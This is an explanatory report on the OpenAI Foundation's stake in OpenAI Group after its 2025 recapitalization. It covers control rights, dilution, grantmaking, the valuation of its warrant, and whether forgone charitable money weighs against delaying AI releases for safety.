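# Financial dependence of the OpenAI Foundation on the company's valuation

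## What does the OpenAI Foundation own and control?

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity and the parent of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT. It chooses the company's directors and probably owns a little under a quarter of its shares. Those shares, together with a right to receive more, make up almost all of the Foundation's wealth. The Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. That mission could at times require it to hold the company back, for example by delaying the release of a model that looks dangerous. A delay could also lower the share price, which would reduce how much the Foundation can eventually give away. The strength of this conflict depends first on ownership, control and cash.

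### The recapitalization of October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Four years later it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money its models required. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in return for a share of future profits capped at 100 times that investment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. The nonprofit's own expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In late 2024, investors supplied $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional business, in which they could own shares with no cap on profits.

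OpenAI completed that change on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is headquartered, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. It did so through a recapitalization, in which a company's owners swap their existing claims on it for new ones, in this case ordinary stock. The stock's value rises and falls with the company's and has no cap. The old nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a business that must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders, such as society's, and report each year on the benefit it provides. The company's own board has considerable discretion over how to weigh those interests and what to report.

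According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of the stock, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to further shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), the chair of both boards, presented the link between the company's success and the Foundation's wealth as a merit of the design, because the stake will pay for the philanthropy and is worth more the better the company does.

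A charity's endowment is the stock of assets it keeps to pay for its work over many years. A cautious charity spreads its endowment over many investments so that no single failure can ruin it, but the OpenAI Foundation has nearly everything in one company. An enterprise foundation is a foundation that owns or controls an operating business. Such foundations are more common in Europe, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that some observers compare OpenAI's arrangement with the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls a maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity under American tax law, not a private foundation, so it doesn't have to pay out 5 percent of its assets each year. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the legal scholar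 Ellen Aprill, defends this reading of the law.

### Control without a majority of the shares

The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of share, Class N common stock. Its 26 percent stake alone would not give it control, because the other shareholders could outvote it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the two restructuring agreements that OpenAI reached with the states, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds this stock, and it can also remove them.

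Accounts differ on whether only the Foundation can remove a director. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the Foundation has the sole power to appoint and remove directors, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In the California text, "sole" applies only to appointment. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, likewise described the Foundation's right to remove directors as non-exclusive. On that reading, someone else may be able to remove a director, but only the Foundation can appoint the successor.

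The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N stock, or create new classes of shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for Class B. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up its Class N stock, but the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

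The Foundation's voting control is therefore separate from its economic ownership, so new investors can reduce its share of the company's value without gaining any say over who sits on the board. The company intends to go public, and Not For Private Gain (2026) asked it to confirm that the Class N powers will remain in place afterward.

In September 2026, nine of the ten Foundation directors who held this power over OpenAI Group also sat on its board, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The tenth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends company board meetings as an observer. The restructuring agreements required a second Foundation-only director by late October 2026, and Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not yet named one.

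### The first tax filing

The Foundation's Form 990 for 2025, the yearly return that American charities file with the Internal Revenue Service, is its first to cover the recapitalization. The New York Times obtained the return and reported on it on 1 December 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces a long extract from that article. On 31 December 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity in the company and rights to shares that it valued at about $26.8 billion. It had begun the year with about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations during the year.

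The total of $167 billion made the OpenAI Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the two holdings account for the whole reported sum, so any other assets were too small to show in a total that large.

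The $140.2 billion is the value of the Foundation's 26 percent stake. If that percentage had not changed since October, it implies a value of about $539 billion for the whole company, some 8 percent more than at the closing. The $26.8 billion, about a sixth of the total, is an estimate of what the right to future shares is worth today. The Foundation may never receive those shares and cannot spend them in the meantime, so for most purposes the equity is the better measure of its present wealth.

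### What new share issues do to the 26 percent

The company's valuation has risen steeply since the recapitalization, but the value of the Foundation's stake has not risen proportionally, because the company has sold new shares to other investors. A quoted valuation can be "pre-money", which excludes the new investment, or "post-money", which includes it. If the Foundation buys none of the new shares, its percentage after a round equals its old percentage multiplied by the pre-money value and divided by the post-money value.

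The $500 billion valuation of October 2025 needs no such adjustment. According to reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, it came from employees selling existing shares to investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank, so the company received no money and issued no stock. Twenty-six percent of $500 billion is the $130 billion that OpenAI announced.

OpenAI's next round closed in March 2026 with $122 billion in committed capital at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026). The pre-money valuation was therefore $730 billion. Multiplying the Foundation's 26 percent stake by 730/852 to account for dilution gives 22.3 percent, worth about $190 billion. Not For Private Gain arrived at the same numbers. Taking 26 percent of $852 billion would ignore the dilution and give $221.5 billion, overstating the stake by more than $30 billion.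 The Foundation gained only from the higher price of the shares it already held.

The 22.3 percent is an outside estimate, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Amazon committed $50 billion to the March round but made $35 billion of that subject to future conditions. Until that part arrives, the same calculation gives the Foundation about 23.2 percent. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported that in August 2026 the company bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, again at a valuation of $852 billion. If OpenAI cancelled those shares, the Foundation's stake rose by about 0.2 of a percentage point. The stake could also be lower than estimated. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in December 2025, and if OpenAI's October count left out any of the shares involved, the Foundation was already below 26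 percent when the March round began. New stock for employees would also reduce its percentage. OpenAI's page on its structure gives only the percentage at the closing of the recapitalization.

In November 2026, investors invested $11 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more to follow, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Press reports do not make clear whether this valuation is pre-money or post-money, but the new money is so small relative to the whole company that it makes hardly any difference.

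| Date | Value of the company | New money | Foundation's share | Value of its stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | none | 26% | $130 billion |
| March 2026 | $730 billion before, $852 billion after | $122 billion | about 22.3% | about $190 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion, before or after unclear | $11 billion to $20 billion | about 22% | $274 billion to $278 billion |

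The percentages for 2026 assume that the March investors pay everything they promised and that no other transaction changed the number of shares. On those assumptions, the company's headline value grew by 150 percent in about a year, and the value of the Foundation's stake grew by a little over 110 percent despite dilution. Dilution on this scale gives the Foundation no financial reason to object to fundraising, as long as new investors keep paying a higher price per share.

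One proposal could reduce the Foundation's percentage stake further. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5 percent stake, then worth about $42.6 billion, as part of a wider arrangement with American AI developers (Avcioglu 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). If the company issued new shares, the Foundation's stake would fall from about 22 to about 21 percent. If the shares came entirely from the Foundation's holding, its stake would fall to about 17 percent, and the other investors would give up nothing. Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI had not clarified where the shares would come from.

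### Pledges, grants and cash

On the day of the recapitalization, the Foundation pledged $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to "AI resilience", by which it means technical work to protect people and institutions against the risks of AI. It set no deadline for spending the money.

Until then it had given very little. In 2024 the nonprofit took in $4,433 in contributions and made $7.6 million in grants, including $1 million to a fund for AI safety and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that it awarded $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits in December 2025. Those awards make up nearly all of the $41 million in the tax filing.

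The Foundation's grantmaking sped up in 2026. In March Taylor promised at least $1 billion within a year, and the Foundation hired people to run its programmes on life sciences and AI resilience. In May it committed $250 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and the economy (NextWaveWire, 2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report.

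Critics find this slow. The $1 billion is about 0.5 percent of the stake at the March valuation, and Not For Private Gain compared it with the 5 percent a year that a private foundation of the same size would have to distribute. The head of the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first grants were embarrassingly small for an organization with OpenAI's resources. The criticism has some merit because the Foundation expects AGI soon, but the critics are comparing the grants with wealth that the Foundation cannot readily spend.

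The Foundation's shares in OpenAI don't trade on an exchange and bring in no regular income. The company was still unprofitable in March 2026, so dividends are unlikely in the near future. To use its shares for grants, the Foundation can sell some privately, if it finds a buyer and the terms of the stock allow the transfer. It can also borrow against them, but it would owe interest and may have to repay early if their value falls. Or it can give the shares themselves to another charity, which would then have the same difficulty turning them into cash.

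It is unclear which of these the Foundation has done, if any. It must have obtained more cash, because its $41 million in grants for 2025 was about three times what it had on hand when the year began, and it paid out several hundred million dollars in 2026. The published summaries of its tax filing do not name a source. The company may have donated the money. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, research, products and other support it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree about the amount. That clause spares the Foundation many running costs, but it does not mention cash for grants. If the company did provide the money, the Foundation would depend on the company for its current spending as well as for its endowment.

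Private sales could probably cover grants on the present scale. The August purchase of employees' shares totaled $7 billion, several times the Foundation's commitments for the year. The $25 billion pledge would be harder to fund this way, since it is more than three times as large as that purchase. A stock exchange listing would make sales of that size much easier. In May 2026 there were reports that OpenAI could list as early as September. It filed confidentially to go public in June, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026), but by November it was planning to list in 2027.

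Until then, the Foundation's wealth depends on the price a few investors pay for a small share of the company. In the November round, OpenAI will sell less than 2 percent of the company even if it raises the full $20 billion. Nairametrics (2026) reported that OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target amid doubts about spending on AI infrastructure. The Foundation's stake of about 22 percent is worth roughly $33 billion less at $1.25 trillion than at $1.4 trillion, a difference larger than everything the Foundation has pledged to give away.

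## How does the Foundation's warrant pay out, and what does it reward?

A warrant lets its holder buy shares from a company at a price agreed in advance. The Foundation's warrant expires in October 2040, 15 years after the recapitalization, and pays only if OpenAI Group's share price is then more than ten times its starting level. It could add trillions of dollars to the Foundation's wealth if the company becomes one of the most valuable in history, but it adds nothing if the company does well without passing that threshold.

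### The published terms

OpenAI has described the warrant in a few lines. On its structure page, it calls the warrant a right to buy shares "at a set price" and says the Foundation receives more equity the further the share price is above the set price at expiration. Taylor instead wrote of a "valuation milestone", which is a looser test because issuing shares can raise the valuation without raising the share price. Ten times the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion is $5 trillion. After the share sales of 2026, a tenfold increase in the share price would require a valuation of about $5.9 trillion, and every further sale of shares will raise that figure.

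OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of shares, the exact price, or the effect of a stock exchange listing, a merger or an early exercise. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* noted at the time that OpenAI called the extra equity "significant" without saying how much. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the formula had not been revealed and doubted that the company would honor the warrant at all.

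The chipmaker AMD disclosed more about the warrant it gave OpenAI in the same month. AMD's public *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025) gives the number of shares (160 million) and the price (one cent each), both of which can be adjusted under its terms.

The warrant's terms could have become public in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a former donor and director, accused OpenAI of breaching its charitable trust. According to a brief OpenAI filed in April 2026, shortly before the trial, Musk's counsel told the judge in March that he would not go into "a great deal of detail" about the recapitalization and would offer only a basic document showing that a conversion had occurred (OpenAI, 2026). On 7 April, Musk asked the court to unwind the recapitalization, but OpenAI objected that the parties had compiled no evidence on his new requests. According to the brief,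 Musk's damages expert started from the company's value multiplied by the nonprofit's share of it, a calculation with no obvious way to account for a warrant.

Published accounts of the Foundation's tax filing give a value for the warrant but not its terms. EconoTimes describes the $26.8 billion entry as "rights" to shares in the company and never uses the word warrant. That the entry refers to the warrant is a strong inference, since OpenAI has announced only one right of this kind. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported that OpenAI recorded a $41.55 billion loss in 2025 from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability". A company records a warrant liability when it may have to hand over shares under a warrant it has issued. Zitron doesn't identify the holder, and the figure combines the warrant with other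 claims.

A stock exchange listing would probably answer most of these questions, because a company must disclose large claims on its stock to prospective shareholders. OpenAI filed its June 2026 draft prospectus confidentially, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

### What the warrant would pay

In financial terms the warrant is a call option, a right but not an obligation to buy at a fixed price. Let N be the number of shares it covers, S the share price on the test date and K the set price, also called the strike. If S is below K, the Foundation lets the warrant lapse and loses nothing. If S is above K, it gains the difference on every share:

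Payoff = N × max(S − K, 0)

To collect this gain by actually buying the shares, the Foundation would need an enormous amount of cash. Suppose the warrant covers shares equal to 10 percent of the company at the October 2025 closing, a number chosen only for illustration. Buying them at ten times the closing price would cost $500 billion. The company could instead hand over only as many shares as the gain is worth, which is a common arrangement:

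Shares received = N × (1 − K/S)

OpenAI's description fits this second formula better. A cash purchase would deliver the same number of shares at any price above the strike, but OpenAI says the Foundation receives more equity the higher the price goes. The results below assume a 10 percent warrant and a strike of exactly ten times the closing price.

| Share price in 2040 (closing price = 1) | New shares, as a percentage of the October 2025 total | Value of the new shares | Value of the Foundation's original shares |
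|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | none | $1.17 trillion |
| 12 | 1.7% | $100 billion | $1.56 trillion |
| 20 | 5% | $500 billion | $2.6 trillion |
| 50 | 8% | $2 trillion | $6.5 trillion |

The last column assumes the Foundation has sold none of its original shares. When the warrant first pays out, those shares would be worth $1.3 trillion, more than 50 times the $25 billion the Foundation has pledged to give away.

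The strike price and the tenfold threshold could also be separate numbers, as with AMD's one-cent strike price. If the Foundation could buy shares at a nominal price once the share price passed the threshold, its payoff would jump at that point from zero to the full value of the shares. OpenAI's statement that the equity grows with the price is evidence against such a jump, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the contract.

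### What the warrant is worth today

The usual tool for valuing an option is the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. It takes five inputs:

- S, the current share price, here set to 1 at the closing of the recapitalization.
- K, the strike, here 10.
- T, the time left. On 31 December 2025, the date of the tax filing's figures, the warrant had about 14.8 years to run.
- r, the interest rate on a safe investment over that period, here 4.5 percent a year. A higher rate makes the option more valuable, because the holder pays the strike only at the end.
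- σ, the volatility, which measures how widely the share price swings from year to year.

The value of a right to buy one share is

C = S × Φ(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × Φ(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), d₂ = d₁ − σ√T, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. The first term is the present value of the shares the holder will obtain, counting only the outcomes in which the option pays. The second is the present value of paying for them. At 60 percent volatility, d₁ is 0.445 and d₂ is −1.863, so the value is 0.672 − 5.138 × 0.0312, or about 0.51. The right to buy a share at ten times its price is thus worth about half a share.

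Dividing $26.8 billion by the value of one such right gives the number of shares the warrant would have to cover. The last column of the table also accounts for the roughly 8 percent rise in the share price by the end of 2025.

| Volatility | Value of a right to one share (closing price = 1) | Probability of any payout in the model | Warrant size implied by $26.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.21 | 3.3% | 22% of the company |
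| 60% | 0.51 | 3.1% | 9.5% of the company |
| 80% | 0.74 | 1.9% | 6.6% of the company |

The warrant therefore probably covers shares equal to between 7 and 22 percent of the company, if $26.8 billion is the warrant's value and the Foundation's accountants used a similar method. The range is wide because the company's stock doesn't trade, so an appraiser has to estimate its volatility from listed companies. Choosing 80 percent instead of 40 changes the answer more than threefold.

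Black and Scholes also assumed that a trader could reproduce the option's payoff by continually buying and selling the underlying shares, which is impossible with OpenAI's. They assumed constant volatility, but OpenAI's value could change in a few large jumps, such as after a technical breakthrough or a ban. Their basic formula ignores dividends, dilution from the new shares, and the chance that the company fails to honor the contract, all of which lower the warrant's value.

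A more basic reason to doubt the $26.8 billion figure is that it depends on rare, extreme outcomes. At 60 percent volatility, the warrant has only a 3 percent chance of paying anything in the model. The model assumes that the share price grows on average no faster than a safe investment, so that percentage isn't a forecast. When the warrant does pay, the share price averages about 42 times the closing price, which would make the company worth $21 trillion even if it issued no more shares. The $26.8 billion may therefore be a poor guide to what the Foundation will receive, even if it follows from a standard method.

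### How much growth the threshold now requires

At the closing, the share price had to grow by 16.6 percent a year for 15 years to increase tenfold. The valuation series implies that in November 2026 a share was worth about 2.1 times its price at the closing. To reach the tenfold mark in the 13.9 years left from December 2026, the price must rise by a further factor of about 4.7, or just under 12 percent a year.

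That rate is far below the growth of the past year, but the company would have to keep it up until 2040. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. If investors kept paying the same multiple of revenue, the company would need about $235 billion of annual revenue to reach the threshold, and more if it issues further shares, which it will probably have to do. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, OpenAI projects that from 2026 to 2030 it will spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in.

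Inflation helps the Foundation unless the contract adjusts the strike price for it. If inflation is 2.5 percent a year, a tenfold increase in the share price over 15 years would be only about a sevenfold increase in real terms.

The rise in the share price has also made the warrant more valuable. The same calculation, using the November price and the warrant size that each volatility implies, gives a value between $55 billion and $78 billion. That is about 20% to 28% of the roughly $275 billion that the Foundation's shares are worth.

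### A claim on extreme success

The warrant increases the Foundation's gain from any rise in the share price, and the increase is greatest at the highest prices. At November's price, a small rise adds between 22 and 47 percent more to the Foundation's wealth than it would with the shares alone, depending on the volatility assumed. The warrant adds even more if the shares reach 50 times the closing price, but it ends up worthless if the company grows fivefold and stays there.

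OpenAI has used this feature to answer critics of the recapitalization. Transformer reported Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, since it was giving up most of the gains from AGI going well, and presented OpenAI's reference to the warrant as a counterpoint. The warrant is probably too small to raise the Foundation's stake to half. Ignoring dilution by other investors, it would have to cover shares equal to 48 percent of the company to do that, even at an unlimited share price. A warrant of 22 percent, the top of the range implied by the tax filing, would raise the stake to 39 percent at most.

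Before October 2025, the nonprofit had a claim to much more of the profits if the company was extremely successful. Investors' profits were capped, and everything above the caps went to the nonprofit. Mowshowitz cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps totaled about $272 billion, but thinks it is too low. On Levine's figure, the nonprofit would have received about 95 percent of $5 trillion in profits. That claim was a kind of call option on the whole company, with a much lower strike than the warrant's. The recapitalization reduced the Foundation's potential wealth, and the critics may well be right that the charity gave up too much. It also reduced the Foundation's financial incentive to gamble on extreme success, which is stronger for a charity that receives nearly all of the gains at the top and little below.

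### Does the warrant encourage risk?

An option holder shares in the gains above the strike price but bears none of the losses below it, so a more volatile price makes the option more valuable. In the table of valuations, doubling the volatility from 40 to 80 percent more than triples the value of the right, even though a payout becomes less likely.

Suppose the company can choose between a safe strategy that is certain to take the share price to 8 times the closing level and a risky one with an even chance of taking it to 16 times that level or to zero. Both strategies give the same average price, so the Foundation's ordinary shares are worth $1.04 trillion on average under each. A 10 percent warrant pays nothing under the safe strategy and an average of $150 billion under the risky one. A Foundation that cared only about its average wealth would prefer the risky strategy, even if the chance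 of success fell from 50 to about 44 percent.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the same temptation in a 1976 paper on the conflicts between a company's managers, owners and lenders. Shareholders of an indebted company keep whatever is left after the lenders have been repaid, and can lose no more than their investment. They may favor a risky project over a safe one that is worth more in total, because the lenders bear much of the loss if the risky one fails. Like those shareholders, the Foundation appoints the board that chooses the company's strategy, so it could act on the incentive.

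But options do not always make their holder want to take more risk. Stephen Ross showed in 2004 that the effect depends on how much the holder values additional money at different levels of wealth. An option makes the holder's wealth more sensitive to the share price, so a cautious holder may want the price to swing less. As a charity, the Foundation can spend its first $25 billion on its best projects, but by the time the warrant pays, it will already have more than a trillion dollars and will probably have run short of equally good ones. If the second trillion does much less good than the first, the Foundation should give little weight to the warrant and should dislike a gamble that could leave it with nothing.

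Ross's objection is persuasive if the board thinks about what the money will buy, but less so if it measures its success by the size of the endowment. The directors also do not personally receive the payoff, unlike the executives with stock options to whom this theory is usually applied.

Financial risk is also different from danger to the public. Borrowing heavily to build data centers would make the share price more volatile without making any model more dangerous, and a model that endangers the public could still produce steady profits. The warrant favors unsafe development only when the same decision increases both financial risk and public danger. An early release might do this if it created both a chance of dominating the market and a chance of disaster.

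### Dividends and mergers

The warrant's undisclosed terms could also affect other decisions the Foundation or its appointees will face, such as whether the company should pay dividends. A dividend takes cash out of the company, which lowers the share price. If the strike price does not fall to match, each dividend makes the warrant less likely to pay out. Although the Foundation needs cash for its grants, it would then have a reason to prefer that the company keep its profits.

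The Foundation might also resist a good merger if it would cause the warrant to lapse, and the company needs the Foundation's approval for a change of control. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI retained its commitment to join forces with any safety-conscious rival that has a good chance of building AGI within two years. Honoring that commitment through a merger could cost the Foundation tens of billions of dollars if the warrant contract doesn't provide for mergers.

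### How a delay would affect it

A delay that lowers the share price for a few months but does no lasting damage would not affect the warrant's payout, which depends only on the price in 2040. The Foundation may want to sell shares during those months to pay for grants, however, and it would get less for them.

The warrant magnifies the loss from a permanent setback. Suppose the share price is on course to reach 20 times the closing level in 2040, and a delay sets the whole path back by six months. The price would then reach only about 18.4 times the closing level, so the Foundation's shares would lose 8 percent of their value and the warrant about 16 percent. If the price had been on course for 12 times, the warrant would lose more than a third. The future is much less certain than these examples assume, which softens the effect, so a permanent 6 percent fall in today's share price would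 reduce the warrant's present value by 7 to 10 percent.

A delay can also protect the Foundation's wealth by preventing a disaster that would destroy the company. In the example of the 20-fold price, a delay would raise the expected value of the shares if it removed more than an 8 percent chance of the company's collapse, but it would have to remove more than a 16 percent chance to raise the expected value of the warrant. The warrant therefore makes caution somewhat harder to justify financially, but only if the company would never catch up after the delay.

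The pressure will grow as the test date approaches, since the company will have less time to recover from any delay. If the share price is just above the threshold in the summer of 2040, postponing a major release by a few months could cost the Foundation the entire payout.

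## Is lost charitable money a reason against delaying for safety?

Lost charitable money is a reason against delaying for safety, but a weak one once the comparison includes the harm that an accident could do to the public. A safety delay postpones or restricts the training or release of a model to reduce risk. If it lowers the company's value, the Foundation will have less to give, and some people its grants would have helped will go without. This gives the directors a charitable reason to hesitate before slowing the company, and the sums are large enough to take it seriously.

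### Who makes the argument?

OpenAI has said that the nonprofit's funding depends on the company's success, but it has not argued that lost funding is a reason against delaying for safety. In late 2024 it argued that the company's success would leave the nonprofit better funded, as Transformer reported. In May 2025 its lawyers answered a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations opposed to its restructuring. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) promised that charitable funding would be "commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits."

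In September 2025, Bret Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company, and in the next paragraph that the mission must always guide safety decisions. In October, he repeated that the company's success would pay for the philanthropy.

None of these statements mentions delay. Taylor and the lawyers were defending the new corporate structure, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have argued publicly that a delay would be wrong because it would cost the Foundation grant money. The argument is only implied. But if philanthropy grows with the company's success, a director could easily conclude in private that less success would mean less philanthropy.

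### What a delay could cost

At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's 22 percent stake is worth $275 billion, so a 5 percent fall in the valuation would cost it about $13.8 billion. That is over 300 times its grants for 2025 and more than half of the $25 billion it has pledged.

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, estimates that the best programmes it has found save a life for several thousand dollars. Even at $10,000 a life, the lost $13.8 billion could have saved about 1.4 million people. The Foundation's plans for 2026 include research on Alzheimer's and on diseases with high death rates, and it hired the head of that work from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, according to Observer. An opponent of delay can add that the grants would almost certainly do good, while the accident the delay is meant to prevent might never have happened.

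Whether a delay would cost 5 percent depends on its length. If investors require a return of 10 percent a year, delaying all of the company's future profits by six months lowers its value by nearly 5 percent, and delaying them by two weeks lowers it by about 0.4 percent. Holding back a single model for the same time costs less, because the company can keep selling its existing products and continue its research.

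The cost would be higher if the company permanently lost customers, and it has a lot of expected growth it could lose. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. If revenue rose steadily at that rate, a three-month setback to the whole business would reduce the year's revenue by nearly a quarter, or about $25 billion. A 5 percent loss of value is therefore plausible for a long delay, but too high for a brief one that doesn't weaken the company's position.

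### When caution pays for itself

A delay can also pay for itself by preventing the company's collapse, and a simple formula gives the break-even point. Let V be the company's value if nothing goes wrong and p the probability of an accident that makes the shares worthless. A delay reduces V by a fraction L and reduces p by d. The expected value of the company is then:

Without the delay: (1 − p) × V

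With the delay: (1 − p + d) × (1 − L) × V

An owner who cares only about the endowment accepts the delay when the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means

d ≥ (1 − p) × L / (1 − L)

For a delay that costs 5 percent, the threshold is about 5.3 percentage points when p is small and 4.2 points when p is 20 percent. A delay cannot eliminate more risk than exists, so this owner would accept a 5 percent loss only if the chance of ruin was at least 5 percent before the delay. The threshold is the same whether the owner holds 1 percent of the shares or half of them.

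The price investors pay already reflects some chance of an accident, so a fall in the share price after a delay does not directly measure L. If investors thought the delay removed enough of that danger, the price would rise.

The Foundation has more reason to be cautious than most shareholders do. An investor who plans to sell next year may have sold before an accident happens, whereas the Foundation expects to hold its shares for many years and has almost no other assets. Diminishing returns to grants strengthen the case for caution. If quadrupling the endowment only doubles the good it does, the threshold for a 5 percent loss falls from 5.3 to 2.6 points, because a small loss then matters less relative to losing everything.

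However, most companies survive their accidents. BP lost about half of its market value in the weeks after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, and it is still in business. If an AI accident would destroy half of OpenAI's value instead of all of it, the threshold for an owner who counts only the money doubles to about 10.5 points. Shareholders also cannot lose more than they invested, however much damage the company does to others. A self-interested permanent owner has a good reason to prevent accidents that would ruin the company, but very little reason to prevent those that mostly harm other people.

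### Counting people outside the company

A charity whose mission is to benefit humanity has to count that harm too. Let W be the value of the Foundation's stake and H the harm an accident would do to the public, expressed as the amount of grant money that would do an equal amount of good. The condition becomes

d ≥ (1 − p) × L / (1 − L + H/W)

To use this formula, the Foundation needs to decide how many dollars of grants are equivalent to one death. American regulators value a prevented death at $10 million or somewhat more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. A charity that can save a life for $10,000 might use that figure instead, because it could make up for each death in an accident by saving somebody else. The table gives the threshold for a 5 percent loss on a $275 billion stake, assuming that p is small and that the accident also makes the shares worthless.

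| Deaths in the accident | Threshold if $10,000 of grants does as much good as preventing one death | Threshold at $1 million | Threshold at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 points | 5.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 1 million | 5.1 points | 1.1 points | 0.13 points |
| 10 million | 3.8 points | 0.13 points | 0.014 points |
| 100 million | 1.1 points | 0.014 points | 0.0014 points |

If a life is valued at the regulators' rate, the Foundation should accept a $13.8 billion loss to reduce the chance of an accident that kills a million people by just over one in a thousand. At $10,000 a life, counting those deaths hardly changes the reduction in risk needed to justify the loss. The forgone-charity argument therefore depends heavily on how much good the Foundation would do with its last $13.8 billion.

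The $10,000 rate is hard to defend for a sum this large. GiveWell's recommended programmes absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and further billions would have to go to less effective work. The Foundation has chosen to fund medical research, AI resilience and help with economic disruption, whose results are all less certain than those of malaria nets. Mowshowitz expects much of the money to return to the company, because the nonprofit will buy OpenAI's services for itself and other charities. If he is right, the grants would do less good than their face value suggests. The thresholds further to the right in the table are probably more realistic.

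People may go without a better medical tool or a cheaper tutor during a delay, and a fair comparison must count that loss too. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948 and that consumers had received nearly all the rest. If AI is similar, the Foundation's 22 percent of the company's gains comes to less than half a percent of the benefits of a new model. A delay could then hurt users far more than it hurts the endowment, although users who can switch to a rival's model would lose less. The main question is whether these users' losses outweigh the harm to potential victims that a delay might prevent, and lost grant money is minor compared with either.

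### A safety charity or a grantmaker?

The argument also assumes that the Foundation's purpose is to give away money. Under its 2020 certificate of incorporation, the nonprofit could pursue its mission by "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research." It could also support the safe development of the technology and the distribution of its benefits. Grants are one means of serving the mission, and control of a leading AI company is another. A director who let the company release a dangerous model in order to protect future grants would be sacrificing the mission for one of the means of serving it.

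The argument that delay is wrong because it loses charitable money would have better suited the structure OpenAI proposed in December 2024, under which the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder without control and spent its money on health care, education and science. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer, a critic of that plan, discussed it in *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, a November 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The value of its shares would have been nearly all that mattered for such a charity, but it would have had no power to delay anything. The attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit keep control over safety. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office had won concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that safety comes first.

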